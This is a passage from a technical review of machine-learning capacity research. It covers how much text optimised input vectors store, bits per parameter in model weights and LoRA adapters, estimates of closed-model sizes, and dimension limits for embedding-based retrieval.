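These figures show little by themselves because the two papers differ in so many ways. Tarasov and colleagues require perfect accuracy, which should lower the score, but they allow twice as many steps and choose a learning rate for each model. They also average the length reached on each text, while Kuratov and colleagues report the longest length on their list that passed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between 1,568 and 2,048 on that list is larger than most of the differences between methods.

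*Progressive Cramming* provides a cleaner comparison, because it tests the same method on ten texts at several learning rates. Pythia-1.4B stored 188 tokens at 0.01, the rate that Kuratov and colleagues used, and 544 at 0.5. Raising the learning rate alone nearly tripled the number of tokens stored.

The team tried several other changes on the same model:

| Search on Pythia-1.4B | Texts | Tokens | Information gain (bits) |
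|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues, learning rate 0.01 | 50 | 160 | 793 |
| Token by token, learning rate 0.01 | 10 | 188 | 581 |
| Token by token, learning rate 0.5 | 10 | 544 | 1,694 |
| Token by token, learning rate 0.5 | 50 | 430 | 1,639 |
| The same, reparametrised | 50 | 500 | 1,874 |
| The same, with a sharpened loss | 50 | 670 | 1,346 |
| Sharpened loss and five times the steps | 50 | 768 | 1,498 |

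Every row uses the same model and vector size, but the highest token count is nearly five times the lowest. Even the last search may not have finished, since it used an average of about 48,300 of its 50,000 steps per text.

The sharpened loss multiplies the model's scores by four before converting them into probabilities. A token with a small lead then counts as almost certain, so the search concentrates on tokens that are still wrong. As a result, more tokens come out right, but their leads are smaller and the vector stores less information, measured in bits.

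Reparametrisation is an even clearer test of the search, because it cannot change what the vector is able to store. Instead of adjusting the vector e directly, Tarasov and colleagues write it as

e = Wz + b,

where z is a short list of numbers, W is a table and b is another vector of full length. Gradient descent adjusts all three. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model from Hugging Face, z has 256 numbers and W has 2,048 by 256, so the search adjusts over half a million numbers. At the end, the researchers calculate e and can discard the rest. The model receives a single vector of 2,048 numbers, as before.

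This search can reach exactly the same vectors as the plain search, because it can adjust W and b freely for each text, and b alone can equal any vector. Only the path that gradient descent takes is different. The vector is therefore not confined to a low-dimensional subspace, although Tarasov and colleagues describe it that way.

| Model | Tokens, plain search | Tokens, reparametrised |
|---|---|---|
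| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 1,697 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 430 | 500 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 957 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 214 | 697 |

For SmolLM2 and Google's Gemma 3, the plain search found less than 40% of the capacity that the reparametrised search found. Part of the improvement may come from larger movements, since SmolLM2's vector travelled over 100 times as far in the reparametrised search. Raising the learning rate in the plain search also helped SmolLM2, but only up to 500 tokens. Reparametrisation needs a suitable learning rate too. At 0.01, it gave Gemma no improvement on ten texts.

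Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Its results showed no clear trend across learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and its information gain with reparametrisation was 4,814 bits, close to the original experiment's 4,866. The best settings in the paper's appendices averaged almost 1,860 tokens in one case and about 5,700 bits in another, so gradient descent can probably do better on this model than these searches suggest. Results also vary a lot between texts. Two sets of runs with the same listed settings averaged 1,064 tokens on ten texts and 1,438 on fifty.

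The constant information gain could result from a limited number of search steps instead of a fixed capacity. Tarasov and colleagues counted how many steps the search needed for each new token, and compared this with how improbable the token was for the model without the vector. Improbable tokens took more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.44 and 0.56 for three other models. If the number of steps needed grows with the number of bits, a fixed number of steps will yield roughly the same number of bits from any text.

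Restarting the optimisation from a new random seed can matter as much as running it for more steps. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two vectors and had the model output the whole text at once, without seeing any of its earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could produce 724 tokens of a book this way. In one test, 256 texts had to share one of the two vectors. Average accuracy over ten random seeds was 83% to 86%, but the best seed for each text averaged 99% or more. With only one seed, sharing would have appeared to reduce how much the vectors could hold. They also limited optimisation to 5,000 steps, which they describe as "often insufficient for convergence".

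### Ranking models by capacity

Since the search affects the result this much, comparisons between models are risky. In the plain search, Pythia-1.4B stored the most text, followed by SmolLM2 and then Gemma. With reparametrisation, Pythia stored the least.

Kuratov and colleagues found that Pythia and other older models used less of their vectors than newer models of the same size, and that larger Pythia models used a smaller share than small ones. They suggested that the larger Pythia models might be under-trained, and that measuring this share could guide further training. In their tests, Pythia-1.4B reached 160 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B reached 512, although their vectors have the same length. In the ten-text runs by Tarasov and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B reached 544 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B reached 402. Tarasov's team used different learning rates for the two models, and a better rate for Llama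 might put it ahead again. But the original gap is not good evidence about how well Pythia was trained, because a learning rate of 0.01 suited Llama-3.1-8B and held Pythia-1.4B back.

Mezentsev and Oseledets used the same learning rate and found that larger Pythia models stored no more than small ones. They wondered whether the architecture was responsible, but the learning rate is at least as likely a cause.

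For the smallest Pythia model, the measured capacity fell instead of rising. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 80 tokens into a vector for Pythia-160M, but Tarasov and colleagues fitted only 11 at a learning rate of 0.5. The stricter accuracy requirement explains some of this drop, but a learning rate too high for such a small model probably explains more.

Sastre and Rosá's experiment has a similar problem. They ran up to 3,000 steps, with a learning rate of 5 for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 1 for the smaller models. The 8B model reproduced all 20 texts of about 213 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced only one of them, and it also failed on 5 of 20 texts of about 23 tokens. They took this as a sign that model size plays an important role. But the other two teams found vectors for several hundred tokens with the same 1B model, and Tarasov and colleagues did so with perfect accuracy. The failures at 23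 tokens must therefore have come mostly from the search.

An experiment with shortened models raises the same doubt. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly on web text to get them working again, and ran the plain search at a learning rate of 0.1. In most families, models with more layers stored more tokens. Qwen3-8B, for example, stored 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. They concluded that a model's depth and width determine the maximum amount a vector can store.

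SmolLM2-1.7B does not fit this pattern. It stored 455 tokens with 8 of its 24 layers and 335 with all 24. The full model stored 957 tokens once the search was reparametrised, so 335 was far below its capacity. The shortened model could in principle have a higher capacity, because retraining changed its weights, but the simplest explanation is that gradient descent works better through 8 layers than through 24 at this learning rate. The rising trend in the other families may well reflect capacity, but these runs cannot show how much of it does.

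### Storing a text and using it

A vector that reproduces a text perfectly may be useless for other tasks. Sastre and Rosá could not get a model to use the stored text for any other task without further training.

Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They placed the vector before the original text, so the model still had all the information it normally has. The scores below cover only cases where the vector reproduced the text perfectly under teacher forcing. Guessing would score 25%.

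| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, with vector | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 41% | 64% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 54% | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44% | 38% | 53% | 49% |

The vector made every model worse at using other text in its input. To find out where the damage occurred, the team blocked the rest of the input from using the vector in some layers of the model. Blocking this in only the first several layers brought HellaSwag scores back to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text stored in the vector. Blocking it in the late layers had little effect on either the scores or the reproduction. The vector thus seems to both supply the stored text and disrupt the model's other work in the early layers.

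Llama-3.1-8B had to write its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 63% with five worked examples in its prompt, but 48% when an optimised vector replaced the examples and the question stayed as ordinary text. With a random vector in place of the optimised one, the score was still 63%, so an unfamiliar vector does not by itself lower the score much. But optimisation may have made the vector much larger than a random one, so a vector optimised for unrelated text would be a stronger control.

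When the vector replaced the question as well, Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM2 and Gemma gave no valid answers. This result is hard to interpret because the search had optimised the vector to make the model write out the prompt, and the model may have been doing that instead of answering.

A model can write out the text stored in such a vector and then continue from it. Tarasov and colleagues had SmolLM2 do this with 16 passages of 32 tokens each. Another language model judged 15 of the reconstructions adequate, 10 of the continuations relevant and 8 coherent. FusionBrainLab, the Moscow laboratory of several of the researchers, therefore goes too far when it concludes in slides about the project that such a vector "stores nothing the model can use".

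Perfect reconstruction therefore does not show that a model can answer questions about a text directly from the vector. The poor scores do not rule out a vector that would allow this, because the loss rewarded only reproduction of the text. In the test with 16 passages, the team also tried a loss that pushes the model's internal activity closer to what the real text would produce. The number of coherent continuations rose from 8 to 10, which could easily be chance.

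## How many bits a model's weights can hold

Training also stores information in a model's own weights, and several teams have measured how much. They train a model to memorise as much as it can, count the bits it memorised, and divide by the number of trainable parameters. Most results are between 0.7 and 4 bits per parameter, well below the 16 or 32 bits that the counting argument allows for weights of ordinary precision.

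### Why random data gives a clean measure

Ordinary text makes it hard to measure how many bits a model has stored. The model may predict a sentence well because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English, and nobody knows how many bits to credit to each. Random tokens remove this ambiguity because they have no grammar to learn and no sequence helps to predict another. If each token in a sequence of 64 is drawn independently from 2,048 equally likely symbols, it carries 11 bits (2,048 = 2¹¹), and the sequence carries exactly 704 bits.

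A model that knows nothing about a particular sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model needs fewer, the saving is information that training put into the weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, write the memorised bits of a sequence x as

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x)), with ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x).

Here Q(x) is the probability of the sequence under the process that generated it, so the first term is 704 bits. The probability that the model gives the sequence is p(x). If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, the encoding takes 128 bits and the model has memorised 576 bits.

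Chance cannot explain savings this large. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so without information about the data it can save k bits or more on at most one random sequence in 2^k. Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random sequences that their small models had never seen, and the models averaged less than 0.25 memorised bits per sequence in every run.

Adding up m(x) over the training set gives the achieved storage, which is how much one training procedure stored within its budget. It is a lower bound on capacity. The formula counts a sequence as zero when encoding it with the model takes more than 704 bits. This is a reasonable way to count storage, since an encoder could write such a sequence out in full instead, but it leaves out partial learning on those sequences.

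### The estimate of 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, whose method Tan's team followed, trained GPT-style transformers from scratch on random sequences, repeating the training with larger and larger datasets. Each run lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step. The total number of memorised bits rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. It was about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.83 when they trained with 32-bit numbers.

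The plateau rules out a lack of data as the explanation for the limit, but not a lack of training. A million steps of 2,048 sequences make about 2 billion presentations. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one million parameters can hold about 5,100 sequences, and in a dataset of that size each sequence would appear about 400,000 times. A model with 20 million parameters can hold about 102,000 sequences, and each would appear only about 20,000 times. With a fixed number of steps, larger models therefore get fewer repetitions of each sequence at the dataset size that should fill their capacity.

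The 2025 paper calls this figure both a lower bound and a clear upper bound. Calling it an upper bound makes some sense under the paper's definition of capacity, which depends on the learning algorithm. If the million training steps count as part of the algorithm, the plateau is an estimate of the most that this kind of training will store from any dataset, and the same model trained in the same way on ordinary text would probably not hold more. It is still an estimate rather than a bound, because the team tried a limited list of datasets and the true maximum could be higher than the largest total they observed.

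The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 under a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?* Its abstract keeps the figure of 3.6 and calls it an estimate of model capacity, but does not describe it as an upper or lower bound.

### Adapters at three training budgets

Tan and colleagues measured LoRA adapters in the same way and also tracked how the result changed with training time. They trained their main model, a small transformer with 2.2 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and then froze it. They attached adapters to its attention layers, its MLP layers, or both. Attention layers combine information from different positions, while MLP layers process each position separately.

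The team trained each adapter at a constant learning rate and copied it along the way. For a budget of 64,000 steps, they copied the adapter after 51,200 steps and trained the copy for another 12,800 while lowering the learning rate to zero. Each measurement therefore comes from a complete training run of the stated length.

| What the team trained | Parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
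|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA rank 5, MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| LoRA rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| 190 input vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

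The last three columns give bits per trainable parameter. The figure for the whole model, the case common to both set-ups, is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit numbers.

For the whole model and the LoRA adapters, measured capacity was 14% to 34% lower at 16,000 steps than at 256,000. More data made little difference. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits from either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 from 8,192. A researcher who checked only that capacity levelled off as the dataset grew could have stopped at 16,000 steps and reported a figure that was a third too low.

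The configurations rank in the same order in all three columns, so Tan and colleagues trust the comparisons more than the absolute values. The gaps between them are less stable. The MLP adapter stored 93% more per parameter than the attention adapter at 16,000 steps, but only 51% more at 256,000. The MLP adapter's lead over the rank-3 adapter on all layers shrank from 0.19 to 0.07 bits, and longer training might reverse it.

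The figure for input vectors, 0.19 bits per number, is the least certain in the table because it comes from a single run on 64 sequences. It is clearly not a general limit for trained input vectors, since gradient descent stored about 1.2 bits per number, six times as much, in the single-vector experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. The setups differed, however, because Tan's 190 vectors were shared across all 64 sequences and Tan's frozen model was thousands of times smaller.

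### Where the readings might end

It is tempting to extend these curves to find the true capacity. Each budget in the table is four times the one before. The rank-16 adapter gained 0.29 bits from the first increase and 0.20 from the second, so the gain shrank by a factor of 0.69. If every later gain shrinks by the same factor, the readings approach

3.40 + 0.20 × (0.69 + 0.69² + 0.69³ + …) ≈ 3.8.

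The rank-1 adapter gained 0.39 and then 0.30, so the second gain was 0.77 times the first, and the same calculation puts its limit near 3.4. At 256,000 steps, the rank-1 adapter stores 30% less per parameter than the rank-16 adapter, but with unlimited training it would store only 12% less. Much of the apparent effect of rank would then be due to differences in training speed.

These estimates assume that the gains shrink by a constant factor. Three readings cannot test this assumption, because any three readings with shrinking gains determine exactly one factor and one limit. The estimates are also very sensitive to small errors. The last rank-1 reading has a standard deviation of 0.03 bits between seeds. Lowering the reading by that much moves the limit to 3.0, and raising it by that much moves the limit to 4.2. For rank 16, the standard deviation is 0.12 bits. If the last reading were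 that much higher, the second gain would be larger than the first, and the calculation would give no limit.

A logarithmic curve fits about as well. On this curve, each fourfold increase in steps adds a constant amount, about 0.25 bits for rank 16 and 0.35 for rank 1, and the fit is within 0.03 bits of all six readings. The curve has no limit near the measured range, although growth cannot continue past the counting ceiling of 32 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues report that growth slows to between 2% and 7% per doubling of the steps. That slowdown is consistent with both curves, because a constant gain is also a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

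One more fourfold increase, to about a million steps, would help to separate them:

| Adapter on all layers | Reading at 256,000 steps | At 1 million, if gains keep shrinking | At 1 million, if growth is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Rank 1 | 2.39 | 2.62 | 2.75 |

The rank-1 adapter would make the better test because the two predictions for it differ by 0.13 bits, about four times the variation between its seeds. For rank 16, the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds. Until somebody runs the rank-1 test, the table supports 3.40 and 2.39 as lower bounds and gives no reliable upper limit.

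### Readings of zero

Tan and colleagues also trained adapters on larger pretrained models, and some of these runs appeared to store nothing. A pretrained model is fitted to ordinary text, so at first it predicts random tokens worse than a uniform guess would. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, initially needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that carries 704, so an adapter has to save 364 bits per sequence before the formula gives a stored amount above zero.

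On this model, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.22 bits per parameter from 3,200 sequences within 16,000 steps. With 6,400 sequences, its measured storage was zero. The adapter had learned something, since the number of bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence fell from 1,068 to about 840, but no training sequence fell below 704 bits.

Doubling the dataset cannot have removed the adapter's capacity. Weights that store 3,200 sequences would still store them after another 3,200 were added, and the formula would count the added sequences as zero bits or more. A solution storing about 2.22 bits per parameter therefore existed, but training on the larger dataset did not find it. This is why the team took the largest reading over several dataset sizes. Even that reading was still rising with more training. On 3,200 sequences, it reached 2.39 bits per parameter at 32,000 steps and 2.53 at 64,000.

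The learning rate caused another zero result on the same model. At a rate of 0.003, a rank-3 adapter on the attention layers had stored 21% of the bits in 1,200 sequences after 4,000 steps, but more training destroyed what it had stored, leaving nothing after 8,000 or 16,000 steps. At a rate of 0.001, an adapter of the same kind finished with 0.53 bits per parameter. An MLP adapter of similar size stored about 2.3 bits per parameter at either rate, so the attention layers seem to store less, but how much less depends heavily on the tuning.

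A rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter when attached to an untrained copy of the 2.2-million-parameter model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained version under the same training. This suggests that an adapter needs the features a model learns in pretraining before it can store much.

That conclusion is wrong. A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the random model, the highest score that any token could get was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. The most probable token could therefore reach only

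e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%,

which still costs about 5.5 of the 11 bits. However well the adapter identified the right token, the frozen output layer could not express much confidence in it. The team added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, and the same adapter then stored 3.23 bits per parameter. The pretrained model reached 2.96 with the same addition.

The cap on confidence only halves the possible saving per token, which cannot explain why the measured value rose more than fourfold, so the low scale must also have reduced storage in some other way. The figure of 0.71 was a fair description of that particular system under that training, but it was badly misleading about random networks in general, as adding one parameter to nearly 200,000 showed.

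### Room that training leaves empty

An adapter can also hold more information than ordinary fine-tuning stores in it. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data of a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, such as a two-digit code belonging to a fictitious user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, stored none of them, even though the same adapter had room for them. This is because GRPO learns from answers that the model itself produces, and the model almost never guessed a code.

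The team connects capacity to privacy because people share adapters trained on confidential data. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters, and at 2 bits each it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data. This lower bound is useful as a warning about how much might leak. Guaranteeing a limit on leakage requires an upper bound, and the only certain one is the size of the file, about 80 megabytes with 16-bit weights.

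### Facts in place of random tokens

Random tokens test raw storage, but most people care about how many facts a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people. Because they chose the possible values for each attribute, they knew how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years carries about 16 bits.

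Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. The figure of 2 held even when they rounded the weights to 8 bits, so the models used a quarter of what the counting argument allows. They conclude that language models "can and only can store" 2 bits per parameter. The experiments show that models can store that much, but showing that they can't store more would need a proof. A team that presented each fact only 100 times would have found a limit of about 1 bit.

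In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) suspected that weak training had made earlier estimates too low. They used random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could answer every question correctly. For each number of facts, they tried 60 combinations of settings under each of two learning-rate schedules, with three seeds per combination, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times.

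The width needed for N facts depended heavily on tuning. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as N^0.75. When they also tuned the weight decay and the details of the schedule, it grew only with the logarithm of N, and a width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. The paper therefore describes capacity as growing exponentially with width.

That description is easy to misread, because the networks also gained parameters through their embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. Each subject had its own token, so the table grew in proportion to the number of facts. For the largest dataset, it held 99% of all parameters. The facts amounted to about 700,000 bits, but the 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold at most 148,000 bits at 32 bits each, so most of the information must have been in the table.

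Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets. They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while using fewer subjects and more relations, which made the table 48 times shorter and raised the necessary width from 6 to 45. Their widths and table sizes give about 2.2 bits per parameter with the longest table and 1.8 with the shortest, so the ratio changed little even though the parameters had moved to a different part of the network.

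The ratio stayed near 2 with 40 times the exposures and far better tuning, which is good evidence that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure was not mainly a result of short training. But this doesn't show that 2 is a ceiling, because Basareh's team counted a model as a success only if it got every fact right, which excludes models that hold more information with a few errors, and all their runs used the same optimiser. Their results for deeper networks may also be too low. Successful runs typically needed half of the allowed steps with one layer but 77% to 91% with more layers, so some of the failed runs may have been close to succeeding.

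### The figure belongs to a training recipe

Capacity per parameter differs for other kinds of model and training. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits per parameter for a time-series model and 1.0 for a vision model, both trained on synthetic data until storage levelled off.

Song and Ye (2026) measured a lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in small transformers trained on random labels. Their paper, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data first and starts to answer new examples correctly only much later. They needed a capacity estimate for transformers that learn modular division. In this arithmetic, whole numbers wrap around to 0 at a prime such as 113, and a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Their training shrank the weights strongly at every step and switched off a random 20% of certain activations,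 both of which discourage memorisation. They state that their maxima are the storage they achieved, not an upper bound for the architecture.

The lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, is the right one for judging whether networks trained with this particular recipe had room to memorise. The training set for the prime 113 would take about 43,000 bits to memorise if its answers were random. That requires about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each, or 12,000 at 3.6 bits. Using the 3.6 figure, which comes from another recipe, would have understated the number of parameters needed by a factor of more than four.

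Networks with estimated capacities well above the size of the dataset still learned the general rule without memorising first. Networks began to grok consistently near the size at which memorising random labels took as long as learning the rule. Across ten primes, the predicted sizes closely matched the observed ones in rank order but were typically 48% too high. Morris and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 paper that grokking begins when a model's capacity is full, but the abstract of the ICML version no longer mentions grokking.

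The amount a model stores can also fall during training. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained language models whose main weights could take only three values, which limits each weight to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. They used synthetic biographies and compared each model with a 16-bit version of the same size. Under a standard schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate, a three-valued model with about 25 million parameters finished training with 0.155 bits stored per parameter, 9% of the 16-bit version's figure.

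Measurements throughout training showed that the models first stored far more than this and then lost most of it, so the final figure is not a limit on what such coarse weights can hold. The loss happened when the learning rate stayed in a particular range for a few hundred exposures. With a schedule that kept the rate high and lowered it quickly in the last tenth of training, the final figure was 0.412 bits. As with Tan's zero readings, more data could make the result worse. Under the standard schedule, the model stored less when the number of people tripled.

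Part of the loss may come from how it was measured. The biographies gave the birth month at random, and the models never learned to predict it. During the collapse, the models became extremely confident in wrong months, while their other predictions hardly changed. The standard formula adds up the errors on all attributes before comparing the total with a uniform guess, so a huge error on the month can cancel out what the model has stored about the employer or the university. The better schedule improved storage 2.7 times by this formula, but only 1.2 times by an estimator based on the work of Morris and colleagues. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost.

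### Guessing the size of closed models

Companies that sell access to their best models rarely publish those models' parameter counts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to infer the count from the facts a model stores. Li argues that a model storing F bits of facts that could not be worked out needs at least F/b parameters, where b is the number of bits each parameter can hold. Li cites values of 2 and 3.6 for b.

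This reasoning treats achieved storage as an upper bound. To prove that a model has at least a certain number of parameters, we must divide by the most that a parameter can hold, but 2 and 3.6 bits are only amounts that parameters have been shown to hold. If a model were shown to know a trillion bits of facts, dividing by 2 would give 500 billion parameters, and dividing by 3.6 would give 278 billion. Dividing by 16, the proven ceiling for 16-bit weights, would give only 62.5 billion.

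Nobody can count all the facts that a model knows. Li's test has 1,400 questions, from common knowledge to the research topics of little-known scientists. Even at 20 bits per answer, a model could store all the answers in 14,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The figure of 2 bits per parameter therefore contributes almost nothing to the final estimates, which come from a comparison with other models. Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that the share of correct answers rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size. A closed model's size is estimated from where its score falls on that line.

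The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91 (a perfect fit would be 1). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. But the 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three in either direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Li describes the method as coarse and says estimates from prices and speed are less uncertain.

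The comparison works only if a closed model's score relates to its size in the same way as the open models' scores do. A model trained to be cautious may refuse to answer questions about people even when it has the information, which can lower its score by tens of percentage points. Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, showing a model each fact ten times as often doubled the amount it stored, so a company that repeats rare facts more often in training could make its model look larger than it is.

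*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that ordinary training leaves much less space for random facts than the storage experiments suggest. On its account, this space is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, because general knowledge takes up most of the room in the weights and training methods discourage pure memorisation. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure the share of the weights left for random facts. If the argument is right, that share could vary between companies with the mix of training data, and a test of rare facts cannot distinguish a large model from a smaller one that devotes more of its weights to them.

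"Size" is also ambiguous for many large models because they are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, Li found that knowledge follows the total number of parameters (R² of 0.67) better than the number used per token (0.41). The method is therefore of little use for estimating how much computation a closed model needs per token.

Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in scores at a given size, which is evidence against the objection that newer models might pack more facts into each parameter. Some of the estimates for the largest closed models lie above 1.6 trillion parameters, where there are no open models to check whether the line continues.

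## How many dimensions an embedding search needs

In 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University used optimisation to find how many documents a search engine can handle with vectors of a given length. The optimisation failed on surprisingly small collections, and the team concluded that real search engines would also fail on collections of that size. But mathematicians had shown in 1985 that the vectors do not have to get longer as the collection grows.

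Many search engines use an embedding model, which turns each document into a vector v of d numbers and each query into a vector u of the same length. A document's score is the inner product

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d,

and the engine returns the k documents with the highest scores. Common values of d run from a few hundred to 4,096.

There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 documents, and a user might want any of them. How large must the embedding dimension d be for every set of k documents to be the top k results for some query?

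### A search that failed at ten documents

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of dimensions an embedding needs to the sign rank of a table of relevance judgments. The table has a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. Its sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and document vectors can have a positive inner product for every +1 and a negative one for every −1. The paper proves that ranking all relevant documents first takes either that many dimensions or one fewer. Some tables have an arbitrarily high sign rank, so for any fixed number of dimensions there are relevance judgments that no embedding can satisfy.

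The theorem is correct, but it does not give the sign rank of the table in which every pair of documents has its own query. For that case, the team ran an experiment with k = 2. They assigned random vectors to n documents and all the queries, then adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, without a language model. Each run stopped when the loss had not improved for 1,000 steps. They added documents until the optimised vectors no longer got every query right, and called that number the critical n.

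| Dimensions | Critical n |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fitted the results closely (r² = 0.999). Extrapolated to the embedding sizes that search engines use, it gave a critical n of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues regarded the experiment as the best case because real embedding models have to compute their vectors from text. If the optimisation cannot solve the problem, they wrote, "real retrieval models will not be able to either". They concluded that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all combinations at web scale. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter covered the work under the headline *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*.

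The number of dimensions needed is a minimum, so a successful search gives an upper bound on it and a failed search gives no bound. In one passage, Weller and colleagues correctly propose the method as a way to find upper bounds on sign rank, but elsewhere they describe it as giving a lower bound.

### Every pair in four dimensions

A short construction shows how far the search was from the true minimum. Give each document its own angle t and the vector

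v(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt)/√k,

which has 2k numbers and length 1. To retrieve the documents at angles a₁ to a_k, consider the product

p(t) = (1 − cos(t − a₁)) · (1 − cos(t − a₂)) · … · (1 − cos(t − a_k)).

No factor is ever negative, and each is zero only at its own angle. The product is therefore zero for the k chosen documents and positive for all others. Multiplied out, it is a constant c plus multiples of cos t, sin t and so on up to cos kt and sin kt. A query vector made of those multiples, with their signs reversed and scaled by √k, gives

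u · v(t) = c − p(t).

The chosen documents all score c, and every other document scores less. This works for any number of documents.

For k = 2, the vectors have four dimensions. Suppose the query should return the documents at 0° and 90°. The product is

(1 − cos t)(1 − sin t) = 1 − cos t − sin t + ½ sin 2t,

so the query vector is √2 · (1, 1, 0, −½), and a document's score is cos t + sin t − ½ sin 2t. The two chosen documents score exactly 1. A document at 45° scores 0.914, and one at 1° scores 0.99985. In four dimensions, gradient descent failed at 10 documents, but with exact arithmetic this arrangement works for a billion.

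Once there are six documents, three dimensions are too few for every pair to have a query that ranks it first. This follows from Radon's theorem, which *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) covers in a primer on the geometry. Any five points in three-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing them) overlap. The smaller group has one or two documents, and if it has one, adding the sixth document makes it a pair and keeps the overlap. A query that ranked this pair first would have to score a point in the overlap both above and below the same threshold, which is impossible. The minimum for pairs is therefore four dimensions for any collection of six or more documents.

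Alon, Frankl and Rödl published a similar construction in 1985, using powers of t instead of sines and cosines. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, applied the geometry to search engines and proved that the minimum number of dimensions is proportional to k and independent of the number of documents. The January 2026 version of their paper states that this contradicts the experimental results of Weller and colleagues.

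### Precision and margins

In a revised version of their paper, Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the sign rank of this table depends only on k. They reply that the construction is infeasible in practice because it needs infinite precision in general.

The objection is fair for large collections. With n equally spaced documents and a query of length 1, the gap in score between an adjacent pair and the next document is about (2π/n)⁴/2.9. For a pair with one document between them, the gap is a quarter of that. The smallest gap is therefore 0.015 for 10 documents, about one millionth for 100, and about one ten-billionth for 1,000. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors would start to change the ranking somewhere between 100 and 200 documents.

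But limited numerical precision cannot explain a failure at 10 documents, where the gap is more than 100,000 times the rounding error. It does not justify the extrapolated figures either, because more dimensions allow much wider gaps.

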